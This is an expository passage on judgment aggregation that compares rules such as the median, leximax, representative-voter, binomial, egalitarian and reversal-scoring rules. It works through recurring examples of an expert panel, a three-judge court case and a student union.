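As the power rises, larger margins count for more relative to smaller ones. At the tenth power, a margin of 5 outweighs 165 margins of 3. Leximax is the limiting case, in which a larger majority outweighs any number of smaller ones. For seventeen members and five propositions, the twelfth power is high enough to give the same result as leximax. The two possible margins closest in ratio are 17 and 15, and 17¹² is more than four times 15¹², so one larger majority always outweighs four smaller ones.

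No finite power is high enough to match leximax for groups of every size, because the margins in a large group can be much closer together. Nehring and Pivato therefore include leximax by allowing an infinite power, using the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. As the power falls towards zero, all majorities count almost equally, so the rule chooses among the Slater outcomes and uses the size of the majorities only to break ties.

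Nehring and Pivato derive the whole family from supermajority efficiency and a condition called *decomposition*. Decomposition requires that if an agenda consists of logically unrelated parts, the group gives the same answers to the whole agenda as it would to each part separately. For instance, the panel's vote on the dredging (E) must not affect its answers about the factory and the filters. Any rule that satisfies both conditions always selects from the outcomes of some additive majority rule, and differs from it only in exceptional profiles, such as those with ties.

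The choice of gain function makes no difference on some agendas. Nehring and Pivato, in their paper on the median rule, give the example of voters who approve or disapprove of each candidate for a committee of fixed size. If no two candidates have the same margin, every additive majority rule elects those with the largest margins. The rules also agree on rankings of three options, except when majorities are equal in size.

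### Size against number

On other agendas, a group has to decide whether it may override a larger majority in order to follow several smaller ones. The median rule allows this when the smaller majorities' margins add up to more than the larger one's, while leximax never allows it.

A supporter of leximax can argue that it has no rate for trading larger majorities off against smaller ones, so nobody has to defend one. The rule depends only on which of two majorities is larger, not on by how much. Nehring and Pivato hold that supermajority efficiency generally has to be supplemented by "cardinal, not just ordinal" trade-offs, but leximax avoids these by giving larger majorities absolute priority.

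A supporter of the median rule can reply with a longer list of wells. If the same ten experts said that solvent had reached twenty wells, leximax would overrule all twenty of their majorities to follow the single majority of eleven. The overruled margins would total 60, whereas overruling the majority of eleven would override a margin of only 5. A supporter of leximax may answer that all twenty disputes depend on whether the factory is leaking, so the median rule counts one disagreement twenty times. The weighted median rule could correct for this, but only if the group agreed on the weights.

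Absolute priority also makes leximax unstable when majorities are nearly equal. With a million copies of the fifteen engineers, leximax still accepts everything. If one more engineer joins who thinks that the valve is sound, the pump and sensor are faulty, and the roof leaks, then "the pump is faulty" and "they are not both faulty" each have one more supporter than "the valve is faulty". Leximax therefore accepts that the valve is sound, although ten million of the fifteen million engineers think it is faulty. The new outcome's total support is almost three million votes lower than the old one's.

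One vote can change the result under any rule, and the median rule decided the panel's case by only 49 to 48. But the median rule changes its verdict only where the two outcomes have nearly equal total support, so the group loses little by that measure. The ranked agenda rule handles the engineers' case better than leximax. Like leximax, it declares the valve sound after the extra vote, but it had already listed that outcome as one of three tied ones. The ranked agenda rule satisfies continuity but not supermajority efficiency, and the reverse is true of leximax.

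The dispute partly depends on whether the group wants a compromise or a consensus. In a compromise, it is hard to see why one extra vote on one question should outweigh millions on others. For a consensus, Nehring and Pivato allow that an answer's plausibility may not rise in proportion to its margin, and that one might even want larger majorities to take absolute priority. The possible lack of proportion is a reason to consider a curved gain function, but not yet a reason to let a majority of eleven outweigh any number of majorities of ten.

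## Rules that treat each person's judgments as a whole

The median, ranked agenda and leximax rules depend only on how many members gave each answer, not on which answers came from the same person. The outcome they choose can therefore fit few members' full sets of judgments, or fit some members' very badly. Several other rules take each member's full set into account. They leave some members out, adopt one member's judgments as the group's, or compare how well possible outcomes fit each member's judgments.

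### Leaving members out or changing their answers

The *Young rule* removes the fewest members needed to make the majority set of those remaining consistent, and the group adopts that set. If the remaining members are tied on a proposition, the rule returns every consistent way of completing the set. Lang and colleagues adapted it from a voting rule that H. Peyton Young proposed in 1977. That rule elects the candidate who would lose no head-to-head contest after the fewest voters are removed.

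The panel of seventeen has to leave out any three of the ten members who think solvent has reached the wells. If it left out only two of them, A and B would still win by eight to seven. With three gone, the remaining fourteen split evenly on A, B and E, but still accept C and reject D. Those two answers rule out a leak, so the panel must reject A and B. It can answer E either way, so the rule returns both outcomes.

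The tie on E is odd, since ten of the seventeen experts expect the dredging and nothing else on the agenda bears on it. When the Young rule removes three experts because of their views on the wells, it also discards their votes on the dredging. The rule therefore violates decomposition, the condition that unrelated parts of an agenda should not affect each other.

It does even worse in the court case, where leaving out any one judge is enough. Without judge 1, the other two agree only that the defendant is not liable, which allows 100, 010 and 000. Without judge 2, the other two agree only on the action, and without judge 3, only on the obligation. Either finding also allows 111. The rule therefore returns all four lawful judgment sets, which doesn't narrow the court's choice at all.

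The *minimal profile change rule*, Miller and Osherson's Full, keeps every member but changes as few individual answers as it can to make the majority judgments consistent, without making any member inconsistent. Under this rule, the panel accepts all five propositions, because overturning the majority against D takes only three changes. Overturning the majorities for A and B would take four, two for each well, and overturning the one for C would take five.

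The median rule gives the same result, because changing one answer reduces a majority's margin by two. The two rules can differ when people cannot change one answer without changing others, as with the fifteen engineers at the pumping station. The median rule accepts everything, overruling the ten engineers who deny that the pump and the valve are both faulty. To reverse that majority, three of them would have to change their minds. Each would also have to declare a second part faulty and revise an answer about the sensor, which makes nine changes. Clearing the pump takes six, because three engineers who blame the pump and the sensor need only change their answers on "pump" and "pump and sensor". Clearing the valve also takes six. The minimal profile change rule therefore returns those two outcomes and not the one that the median rule selects.

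Endriss and colleagues call this the *Dodgson rule*, after the voting rule that Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, described in 1876. Dodgson's rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates in the voters' rankings to beat every rival. Lang and colleagues say the judgment rule resembles Dodgson's but does not exactly match it.

Both descriptions are correct, because the two papers set up the problem differently. Lang and colleagues apply the same constraint to the members and the group. If that constraint requires full rankings, the changed majorities have to form a complete ranking, which is more than Dodgson required. If it requires only a top candidate, the changed ballots no longer have to be rankings. Endriss and colleagues allow separate constraints, so voters can submit rankings while the group only has to find a winner, which gives exactly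 Dodgson's rule. The two definitions are equivalent when the members and the group have the same constraint.

### Letting one member speak for the group

A group can also adopt the judgment set of one of its members. That member can differ from one decision to the next, and the rules vary in how they choose the member. The best known are the *plurality-voter*, *average-voter* and *majority-voter* rules. *Representative-Voter Rules* (Endriss, 2014) adds a *ranked-voter* rule modelled on ranked pairs.

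| Rule | Which submitted judgment set it adopts | Result for the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality-voter | The one that most members hold | C only |
| Average-voter | The one with the smallest total distance to all members | All five |
| Majority-voter | The one closest to the majority set | A tie between all five and A, B and E |
| Ranked-voter | The one left after following the largest majorities first, as far as some member's views allow | C only |

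The panel members submitted only three different judgment sets. The plurality-voter rule picks the one held by the seven who blame only the filters, although each of the other ten disagrees with them on four of the five propositions. The average-voter rule picks accepting all five, which has a total distance of 36, compared with 40 for both accepting A, B and E and accepting only C. This rule is the median rule restricted to the submitted sets, and the majority-voter rule is the Slater rule with the same restriction. On the panel, the restriction changes neither result.

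It does matter for the ranked-voter rule. Once the panel has accepted C and rejected D, only the bloc of seven is left, and they reject the dredging. The ranked agenda rule accepts C and E, but no expert holds exactly that view.

Endriss and Grandi (2014), in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voters*, argue for rules that choose one member's judgment set as the group's. Such rules are quick to compute and easy to explain, and the outcome satisfies any constraint that every member satisfies, even if nobody has written the constraint down. Only rules of this kind can guarantee this, because a rule that ever returned a judgment set nobody had submitted would fail under a constraint that allowed only the submitted ones.

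A representative can also come close to the best compromise. In one of Endriss and Grandi's examples, 41 voters decide on three issues. Twenty vote 011, ten vote 101 and eleven vote 110. The majority outcome, 111, differs from each voter's judgments on one issue, which makes 41 disagreements in total. Nobody voted for 111, but adopting 011, which twenty voters chose, causes only one more disagreement, 42 in total.

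The choice of representative matters more in their example with 23 voters and five issues:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 voter | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 voters | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 10 voters | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 10 voters | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | No | No |

The majority-voter rule picks the pair in the second row, who differ from the majority set only on issue 1. But 21 of the 23 voters disagree with them on that issue, while the votes on the other issues are almost even. The average-voter rule takes the size of the majorities into account and returns a tie between the two blocs of ten. Each bloc's judgment set has a total distance of 48, compared with 65 for the pair's.

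Endriss and Grandi prove that under either rule the total distance is always less than twice the smallest that any consistent outcome can achieve, unless that smallest total is zero, in which case the rules achieve it too. For the average-voter rule, the reason is simple. Let J be the median rule's outcome, with total distance T, and let d be the distance from J to the member closest to it. Since d is the smallest of the n distances, it is at most T/n. The distance from this member to any other is at most d plus that other member's distance from J. Adding these up over the other n − 1 members gives

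(n − 1)d + (T − d) = T + (n − 2)d ≤ 2T(n − 1)/n

which is less than 2T. The average-voter rule does at least as well as this member.

No better guarantee is possible for a rule that always picks a member. Suppose seventeen people vote on seventeen unrelated propositions, and each accepts a different one. Rejecting every proposition gives a total distance of 17, but adopting any member's judgment set gives 32. A guarantee is still useful because a badly chosen member can give a much larger total. If all members but one agree and the dissenter holds the opposite view on every proposition, adopting the dissenter's judgments makes the total n − 1 times the minimum.

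The guarantee of consistency holds only if the group's constraint is no stricter than the members'. The council with the limited budget does not meet this condition. Councillor 5 recommends all three projects, and these judgments have the smallest total distance to the others', so the average-voter rule selects a plan that the council cannot afford.

The result also depends on who takes part, since each new judgment set gives the rule another option. *Judgment Aggregation under Issue Dependencies* (Costantini, Groenland and Endriss, 2016) describes a group of 31 in which ten people accept only the first of three propositions, ten only the second and eleven only the third. In a second group of three, two people accept only the third proposition and one rejects all three. The average-voter rule accepts only the third proposition in each group. When the groups merge, it rejects all three, because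 the person who rejects everything is then closest to the rest. The first group might well have preferred that compromise from the start, but none of its members had submitted it.

### Counting shared combinations of answers

Costantini and colleagues focus mainly on a different problem, which they illustrate with a party menu. Twenty-three people each propose one dish and one drink. Eleven want chips and beer, ten want caviar and champagne, and two want caviar and beer. Majorities favour caviar, by 12 to 11, and beer, by 13 to 10. That menu meets the requirement of one dish and one drink, so every majority-preserving rule selects it, although only two people proposed it. The votes suggest that most of the group think certain dishes and drinks belong together, which counting support for each item separately cannot reflect.

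Their *binomial rules* give an outcome credit for the combinations of answers that it shares with each member. Let Agr(J, Jᵢ) be the number of propositions on which the outcome J agrees with member i. The binomial-k rule chooses the consistent judgment sets J that maximise

sum over all members i of (Agr(J, Jᵢ) choose k)

where "a choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things from a. Someone who agrees with the outcome on three propositions shares three single answers, three pairs and one trio with it. With k = 1, the rule adds up single agreements, so it is the median rule. If k is the total number of propositions, only complete agreement counts, and the result is the plurality-voter rule.

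With k = 1, caviar and beer beat chips and beer by 50 points to 48. With k = 2, chips and beer win by 68 to 33. The panel's decision changes with k too:

| Outcome | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all five | 49 | 72 | 64 | 30 | 6 |
| Accept C only | 45 | 70 | 70 | 35 | 7 |
| Accept C and E only | 48 | 52 | 28 | 7 | 0 |

Accepting C and E comes within a point of winning under the median rule, but it quickly falls behind as k rises because it matches no one's judgments completely. The other two outcomes each match those of a whole bloc. Accepting all five also agrees on A, B and E with the four members who doubt the filter failure, and when k = 2 this agreement still outweighs the extra member in the bloc of seven.

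A binomial rule can also combine several values of k, with a weight for each. If it weights combinations of every size equally, each further agreement with a member roughly doubles that member's contribution to the score. Costantini and colleagues thought this gave large combinations too much influence, so they tested two versions that reduce it. The *normalised* rule divides the count for each size k by the number of possible combinations of that size. The *exponentially normalised* rule divides that count by the number of propositions raised to the power k.

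The test used TripAdvisor reviews of 1,850 hotels, with an average of 68 reviews per hotel. Guests had rated value for money, rooms, location, cleanliness, front desk and service. Four or five stars counted as a yes and anything lower as a no. The task was to combine each hotel's reviews into a single set of six answers. Any combination of answers was allowed, so the median rule was the same as majority voting on each aspect.

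Majority voting gave the same answers as the normalised rule for 75% of the hotels, and the same as the exponentially normalised rule for 84%. Costantini and colleagues then selected the most polarised hotels, the 31 that scored at least 0.5 on their measure of polarisation. The measure multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how strongly answers on different features go together and one for how evenly guests are split on each feature. For these 31 hotels, majority voting matched the two binomial rules in 13% and 16% of cases.

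For a typical polarised hotel, majority voting approved half of the features and rejected the rest, while the normalised rule tended to approve all six or none. Costantini and colleagues compared the results by imagining a reviewer whose readers "like" a review if they agree with it on enough of the six features. Majority voting got the most likes when agreement on up to three features was enough. When readers required agreement on more features, the binomial rules did better, and the exponentially normalised rule did best. The binomial rules also preserved more of the links between features, scoring 0.83 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 for majority voting. They matched slightly fewer individual answers, 95% and 97% as many as majority voting did.

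These results show that the binomial rules work as designed on real data, but not that they produce better reviews. The score favours these rules because it rewards the near-complete agreement they were built to achieve, and the large differences come from 31 hotels chosen because opinions of them were polarised. Someone deciding whether to book might learn more from a mixed review than from one that agrees with half of the guests and contradicts the other half on everything.

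### Protecting the people worst served

In *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021) object that a large enough majority can cancel out a minority's views entirely. Suppose a student union is buying paintings for its office and most members love pop art. If the president follows the majority on every painting, a few members will have to work in a room they detest. She might do better to choose a selection that nobody strongly dislikes.

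The *MaxHamming rule* does this by minimising the largest distance between the outcome and any member's judgments. When the members may give any combination of answers, it becomes *minimax approval voting*, a method for electing committees. The table compares several outcomes for the panel's three blocs.

| Outcome | Distance to the 6 | Distance to the 4 | Distance to the 7 | Largest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
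| Accept all five | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 36 |
| Accept A, B and E only | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| Accept C only | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| Accept C and E only | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 37 |
| Accept A, B, C and D | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 39 |
| Accept A and B only | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 43 |

No outcome is within a distance of 2 of every expert's judgments, but seven are within 3, so the MaxHamming rule returns all seven. These are the last three in the table and four others: {A, C, D, E}, {B, C, D, E}, {A, E} and {B, E}. Four of the seven accept that solvent has reached one well but not the other, although each of the seventeen experts gave the same answer for both wells. No expert submitted any of the seven.

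The MaxHamming rule produces so many ties because it compares only the largest distances. In an example from Botan and colleagues, one outcome is at distances 2, 6 and 6 from three members, and another is at 4, 4 and 6. The second is more equal and has the same total, but the rule returns both. A natural refinement would minimise the number of people at the largest distance, then the number at the next largest, and so on. For the panel, this would select C and E, which leave ten experts at distance 3, while each of the other six outcomes leaves at least eleven.

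Botan and colleagues contrast the student union with a kindergarten teacher who is choosing toys. The teacher mainly wants to prevent envy, so she tries to satisfy the children about equally, even if none of them really likes the toys. *MaxEq*, a new rule that Botan and colleagues propose, minimises the gap between the members closest to the outcome and those furthest from it. For the panel, the smallest possible gap is 2, and thirteen of the eighteen consistent outcomes achieve it.

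The two aims can conflict. Suppose two members vote 110000 and 001100 on six propositions, and the only other permitted judgment sets are 010000 and 111111. The MaxHamming rule chooses 010000, which is at distance 1 from one member and 3 from the other. MaxEq chooses 111111 because it is at distance 4 from both. Both members are further from 111111 than from 010000, so MaxEq makes them equal by making both worse off. A teacher who has to stop a fight may accept this, but it is hard to see why the members themselves would.

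*Nash Social Welfare in Judgement Aggregation*, a master's thesis (Baanders, 2023), presents the *Kemeny-Nash rule* as a compromise between the median rule and the MaxHamming rule. All three rules can be described in terms of each member's satisfaction, which is the number of propositions on which she agrees with the outcome. The median rule maximises the sum of satisfactions, which makes it utilitarian in the terms of welfare economics, while the MaxHamming rule maximises the lowest satisfaction. The Kemeny-Nash rule chooses the consistent judgment sets with the largest product of satisfactions. This product increases when everyone gains, and for a given sum it is largest when the satisfactions are equal.

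If only judges 2 and 3 heard the contract case, the median rule would return 100, 010 and 000, each with a total of four agreements. Adopting either judge's own view gives satisfactions of 3 and 1, with a product of 3. Rejecting all three propositions (000) gives 2 and 2, with a product of 4, so the Kemeny-Nash rule selects 000. With all three judges present, 000 scores zero because judge 1 disagrees with every part of it, and the three judges' own views tie.

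For the panel, accepting C and E gives ten experts a satisfaction of 2 and seven a satisfaction of 4. The product is 2¹⁰ × 4⁷ = 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. The next best outcomes reach 2²³, and accepting all five only about 1.3 million. Under a product, doubling one person's satisfaction from 1 to 2 counts as much as doubling another's from 2 to 4. Accepting all five leaves the seven experts who blame only the filters with a satisfaction of 1, and the complete agreement of the bloc of six does not make up for this. A binomial rule with a high k, by contrast, gives the most credit for a member's last few agreements.

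### One dissenter against a large majority

All three egalitarian rules can overrule a nearly unanimous group for the sake of one person. Suppose 999 students want to buy all five paintings on offer, one wants none of them, and the union can afford any selection. Under the median rule, the union buys all five. Under MaxHamming or MaxEq, it buys two or three. Those two rules don't depend on how many students are on each side, so the result would be the same with one student for the paintings and 999 against.

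Lang and colleagues prove that the MaxHamming rule can exclude the majority set even when that set is consistent. In their proof, three of five members hold the same judgment set, but the rule selects another member's set because it lies between the extremes. Botan and colleagues show that no rule can satisfy both majority preservation and either of their two egalitarian conditions. When two people disagree, an egalitarian rule favors a compromise, and adding more people who share one of the two views does not change that compromise.

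The Kemeny-Nash rule gives more weight to how many people hold each view. Under this rule, the union buys four of the five paintings, so 999 students have a satisfaction of 4 and the dissenter has a satisfaction of 1. Buying all five would reduce the dissenter's satisfaction to zero, which would make the whole product zero. Baanders calls this the "Zero-Effect". It works like a veto for anyone who disagrees with an outcome completely, but it disappears if they agree with any part of it. If the dissenter liked just one of the paintings, the union would buy all five, including the four the dissenter dislikes. A dissenter with a more moderate view therefore gets less of a concession, which could tempt people to exaggerate their disagreement.

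Baanders also considers a version that replaces a satisfaction of zero with a small positive number λ. This removes the veto, but the size of the majority needed to prevail then depends on λ, and the problem itself gives the union no basis for choosing that threshold. With λ = 0.01, 21 students who want all five paintings outweigh one who wants none, but with 20 the union buys only four.

Baanders at first thought a single dissenter's veto might be a weakness, but later abandoned this view. The majority's combined loss is larger than the dissenter's gain only if its members remain much better off than the dissenter, and a rule that combines fairness with efficiency is meant to accept some losses of this kind. The paintings example supports this argument, since each student in the majority gives up one of five while the dissenter goes from nothing to one. The argument is a weaker defence of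 the MaxHamming rule, which makes everyone else give up two or three.

The reply also depends on the assumption that disagreeing with the outcome is a kind of harm. This is plausible for people who have to live with the paintings, or with shared decisions about what to do, but much less so for the panel of seventeen. An expert who is wrong about the wells, the filters and the reservoir is not treated unjustly when the panel rejects all of her answers, and the people who drink the water have no reason to want the panel to compromise with her. If the panel instead had to decide which repairs seventeen households should pay for, a household that got nothing it wanted would have a much stronger complaint.

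## Scoring rules and alternative measures of distance

An expert on the panel of seventeen who blames only the filters can change her answer on the dredging (E) and keep all her other answers. But if she accepts the northern well (A), she must also change her answer on either the filters (C) or the combination of a leak and a filter failure (D). The median rule counts each of her answers as one vote despite this difference.

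Researchers have developed two opposing ways to weight answers that are linked to each other. One gives them extra weight, because a person would have to revise more of her views to abandon one of them. The other gives them less weight, because they may express a single opinion that the group should not count several times. In the court case, the two approaches lead to opposite verdicts.

### Scores in place of votes

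Dietrich (2013), in *Scoring rules for judgment aggregation*, adapts a familiar type of voting rule, in which voters give points to candidates. A *scoring rule* for judgments gives every answer φ a number s(Jᵢ, φ) that depends on member i's whole judgment set Jᵢ. The group adopts the consistent judgment set J that maximises

sum of s(Jᵢ, φ) over all members i and all answers φ in J

If an answer gets 1 point from each member who gives it and 0 from every other member, the total score of J is its support, and the scoring rule is the median rule.

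As with the weighted median rule, scoring the premises highly enough gives the premise-based procedure. Dietrich proves that, when an odd number n of judges decide the contract case, the scoring rule and the premise-based procedure always agree if and only if a premise scores more than n − 2 times as much as the conclusion. The ratio has to be this high because, in the group of 101, the judges accept the obligation by a margin of 1 but reject liability by a margin of 99. To find the defendant liable anyway, the court must give the first margin more weight than the second. The conclusion-based procedure is equally extreme because it requires a score of zero for the premises. Dietrich suggests that a court might prefer scores between these extremes.

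Scores can also repair quota rules, whose results may be incomplete or inconsistent. If an answer needs m votes out of n, let each member who gives it contribute n + 1 − m points and each member who rejects it −m points. The total is positive exactly when the answer reaches its quota, so the scoring rule agrees with the quota rule whenever the quota rule gives a complete and consistent result. Suppose the three judges require unanimity to reject liability and a simple majority for everything else. Under the quota rule, they find that there was an obligation and that the defendant broke it, but leave liability open. Under the scoring rule, they also find the defendant liable. If every answer has the same quota, however high, the scoring rule is the median rule.

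### How much a person would have to change

Dietrich's main proposal is *reversal scoring*. An answer's score is the smallest number of answers that the member would have to change, including this one, to reach a consistent judgment set without it. Answers she already rejects score zero. For the panel, each member's scores are:

| | Each of the 6 | Each of the 4 | Each of the 7 | Total for yes | Total for no |
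|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, 1 | Yes, 1 | No, 2 | 10 | 14 |
| B | Yes, 1 | Yes, 1 | No, 2 | 10 | 14 |
| C | Yes, 2 | No, 2 | Yes, 1 | 19 | 8 |
| D | Yes, 2 | No, 2 | No, 1 | 12 | 15 |
| E | Yes, 1 | Yes, 1 | No, 1 | 10 | 7 |

The higher-scoring answers happen to be consistent, so the panel accepts only C and E, with a total of 14 + 14 + 19 + 15 + 10 = 72, compared with 61 for accepting all five propositions. The ten experts who think that solvent has reached the wells lose to the seven who disagree, because each of the ten could give up one well and keep the other. The ranked agenda rule gives the same outcome, but because of the size of the majority against D.

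In the court case, each of judge 1's answers scores 2. Judge 2's acceptance of the obligation scores 1, because she could reverse it without changing her other answers, and her rejections of the action and of liability score 2 each. Judge 3's acceptance of the action likewise scores 1, and the rejections of the obligation and of liability score 2 each. The judgment sets 100 and 010 tie with 9 points, ahead of 111 and 000 with 8. The defendant is therefore not liable, but the tie leaves open whether the action or the obligation was missing.

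Dietrich suggests that the scores measure how strongly a member holds each judgment, but they do so only in a limited sense. A score counts how many other answers would have to change, which depends partly on what the water authority put on the agenda. An expert who has found solvent in a water sample may be almost certain about that well, yet her answer scores 1. A colleague who thinks the factory is not leaking, but is not very confident, gets 2 points for that answer.

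### Why rankings give the Borda rule

Suppose a voter ranks x above y, with some other options between them. For each option z in between, her judgments "x is better than z" and "z is better than y" together imply "x is better than y". To reverse that last judgment, she must also reverse at least one of the other two for every such z. Moving y to just above x reverses exactly one judgment for each z, plus the judgment on x and y. The total number of reversals equals the difference between the Borda points she gives to x and to y.

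The total score of "x is better than y" across all voters therefore exceeds that of "y is better than x" by the difference between the two options' Borda totals. The winning ranking orders every pair by these totals, and an order based on totals cannot contain a cycle. Reversal scoring thus extends the Borda rule to agendas that have no candidates to give points to. Other voting rules that award points by position are also scoring rules, with the difference in points between two options as the score.

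### Counting the grounds for an answer

Another method, which Dietrich calls *entailment scoring*, counts the sets of a member's judgments that imply an answer. Judge 2's rejection of liability, for example, follows from itself and, separately, from her rejection of the action. Counting every such set would inflate the score, because adding irrelevant judgments to one set makes another that also implies the answer. Dietrich therefore proposes *disjoint-entailment scoring*, which counts only sets that have no judgment in common, and *minimal-entailment scoring*, which counts only sets that would no longer imply the answer if any judgment were removed.

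Both refinements match reversal scoring in the court case, and the disjoint version also gives the Borda rule for rankings. On the panel, only the disjoint version gives the same scores as reversal scoring. The six experts who accept everything have three minimal grounds for D: D itself, the northern well with the filters, and the southern well with the filters. The last two share the judgment about the filters, so the disjoint version counts only one of them.

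The extra ground raises the total for D to 18, against 15 for its rejection. With minimal-entailment scoring, the panel therefore accepts C, D and E. It concludes that the factory is leaking and the filters are failing, but that solvent has reached neither well. No expert believes this combination. The panel also needlessly overrules the majority against D, since rejecting D and keeping the other four answers would have been consistent. Asking about a second well has created a new argument for the leak without adding any evidence.

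### Counting a linked disagreement once

Slavkovik and Ågotnes, in *Measuring Dissimilarity between Judgment Sets*, complain that researchers typically borrow distance measures from other fields with little thought about whether they suit logically related answers. Duddy and Piggins (2011), in *A measure of distance between judgment sets*, object more specifically that the Hamming distance can count one disagreement as two. Judges 1 and 2 both accept the obligation, so for each of them the defendant is liable exactly if the defendant did the act. They disagree only about whether the defendant did it, but the Hamming distance counts their different answers on liability as a second disagreement.

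Duddy and Piggins instead count steps between neighbouring judgment sets. One consistent judgment set lies *between* two others if it agrees with at least one of them on every proposition. Two sets are neighbours if no other set lies between them, and the distance between any two sets is the length of the shortest path from neighbour to neighbour. The court's four lawful judgment sets form a ring that runs from 111 to 100, 000, 010 and back to 111. Judge 1's set is one step from each of the other judges' sets, which are two steps from each other. The total distance from the three judges' sets is 2 for 111, 3 for 100 and 010, and 4 for 000, so the defendant is liable.

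On this agenda, the new distance is the number of premises on which two judgment sets differ. Minimising it gives the same results as the premise-based procedure, without anyone having to specify which propositions are the premises. Reversal scoring favoured the defendant because judge 2's rejections of the action and of liability support each other. Duddy and Piggins treat the same connection as a reason to count the two rejections as one. Their objection is convincing where one answer merely follows from another, as a verdict follows from the findings, but it is weaker where people have separate evidence for each linked answer.

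For the panel, minimising the new distance means accepting all five propositions, with a total distance of 32. The next best outcome, accepting only A, B and E, has a total of 34. The blocs of six and four are now one step apart, because once both agree that there is a leak, C and D must be either both accepted or both rejected. If the water authority had asked only about the northern well, a change that reversed the median rule's result, accepting all four remaining propositions would still win, by 25 to 27. Exact duplicates never affect this distance, because they do not change which judgment sets lie between which others.

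Duddy and Piggins show that their measure is the only one that satisfies five conditions. The first three are the usual requirements for a distance:

- The distance is zero only between identical judgment sets.
- It is the same in both directions.
- A detour is never shorter than the direct route.

The fourth condition applies when some judgment set lies between two others. It requires the distance between those two to equal the sum of their distances to some third set. The Hamming distance meets the first four conditions but fails the fifth, which requires neighbours to be at distance 1.

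For rankings without ties, the two distances are the same, so minimising either one gives the Kemeny rule. They differ if voters may rank options as tied. Reversing a ranking of three options then takes six steps under the standard measure but only four under the new one, because a single step can move an option past several tied ones.

Dietrich points out that reversal scoring can also use this distance to measure how far a member would have to move to give up an answer. In the court case, every answer a judge gives then scores 1, so linked answers lose the extra weight that reversal scoring gave them, and the median rule's three-way tie returns.

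### Another route to the Borda rule

Duddy, Piggins and Zwicker (2014; journal version 2016) start from a different problem in *Aggregation of binary evaluations: a Borda-like approach*. Ten teachers must divide three students between a higher and a lower class, and neither class may be empty. Four teachers put students 1 and 2 in the higher class, three choose 2 and 3, and three choose 1 and 3. The students get 7, 7 and 6 votes for the higher class, so majority voting would leave the lower class empty.

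The *mean rule* places a student in the higher class if her votes exceed the average, here 20/3, so student 3 goes to the lower class. Among divisions in which nobody in the lower class has more votes than anybody in the higher one, the rule chooses the one that minimises the sum of the differences in votes between classmates. It is also the only rule that satisfies counterparts of the conditions Young used to characterise the Borda rule in 1974.

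The mean rule applies to agendas whose constraint excludes exactly two combinations of answers, each the opposite of the other. Rankings of three options have this form because transitivity excludes only the two cycles. In this case, the mean rule returns the Borda ranking. With four options, transitivity excludes more combinations, so the rule no longer applies.

Duddy, Piggins and Zwicker propose *infeasibility scoring* to cover more agendas. The score of an answer is the number of changes needed to reach an inconsistent judgment set that would become consistent if this answer were dropped. Infeasibility scoring agrees with the mean rule where that rule applies, and with the Borda rule for any number of options. In the court case, it gives each judge's answers a score of 1, so the result is the same three-way tie. It cannot handle the panel's agenda, because the dredging (E) never contributes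 to a contradiction and so neither answer about it has a score.

They also warn against using the mean rule just because an agenda has the right form. Suppose four people shortlist twenty job applicants. Three of them each choose five applicants and the fourth chooses four, with no overlap. The average is 19/20 of a vote per applicant, so the nineteen applicants with one vote each get an interview. If the fourth person then adds the remaining applicant and one whom a colleague has already chosen, the average rises to 21/20 and the number of interviews falls from nineteen to one.

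### When people leave questions unanswered

If an expert on filters has no view about the wells, the group has to decide how much weight to give a partial set of answers.

Suppose judge 2, who holds 100, sits with one colleague who says only that the defendant is liable. If each stated answer counts for one point, 100 wins by three points to two. If each judge has one point to divide equally among the answers she gives, 111 wins by 4/3 to 1, because the colleague puts her whole point on liability. We could also fill in what the colleague's answer implies. Liability requires both the obligation and the action, so her full judgment set is 111, and 100 and 111 tie.

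None of these treatments is obviously right. Dividing the points gives people an equal say overall, but lets somebody who answers only one question outweigh, on that question, a colleague who answers them all. Counting each answer equally gives more influence to people who answer more questions, whether or not they are better informed. Terzopoulou, Endriss and de Haan characterised scoring rules for incomplete judgments in 2018.

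Quota rules raise a similar question when members abstain. If four members accept a proposition, one rejects it and five abstain, the proposition has the support of four-fifths of those who voted but less than half of the whole group. In *Quota rules for incomplete judgments*, Terzopoulou (2020) considers thresholds that depend on the number of abstentions or on the margin between the two sides, and characterises three classes of such rules by their formal properties.

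### Overturning a consistent majority

Reversal scoring does not simply count votes, and it can violate majority preservation, unanimity and monotonicity. Suppose three voters rank the options a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. Majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and a to c, so the majority set is a consistent ranking with a on top. But b has 7 Borda points and a has 6, so reversal scoring puts b first, violating majority preservation. The three voters who prefer a to b rank them next to each other and contribute 3 points in total to that judgment. The other two rank a two places below b and contribute 4 points in total to the opposite judgment.

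The distance proposed by Duddy and Piggins has the same problem on other agendas. Lang and colleagues show this with a profile of eleven members, who could be inspectors judging whether each of three valves is open and whether each pair is in the same position.

| | Valve 1 open | Valve 2 open | Valve 3 open | 1 and 2 alike | 1 and 3 alike | 2 and 3 alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 members | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
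| 3 members | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 2 members | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 2 members | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| 2 members | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes (6) | Yes (7) | Yes (7) | Yes (6) | Yes (6) | Yes (7) |

The majority judgments are consistent, and two inspectors hold exactly those judgments. But any two of the eight consistent judgment sets are neighbours, because no third consistent set contains all the answers that the two share. Any two different sets are therefore at distance 1, and the rule picks the most common judgment set. Three inspectors think that only valve 1 is closed, so their view wins with a total distance of 8, against 9 for the majority set. Reversal scoring avoids this mistake on this profile. Every answer that an inspector gives scores 3, so the rule behaves like the median rule and returns the majority set.

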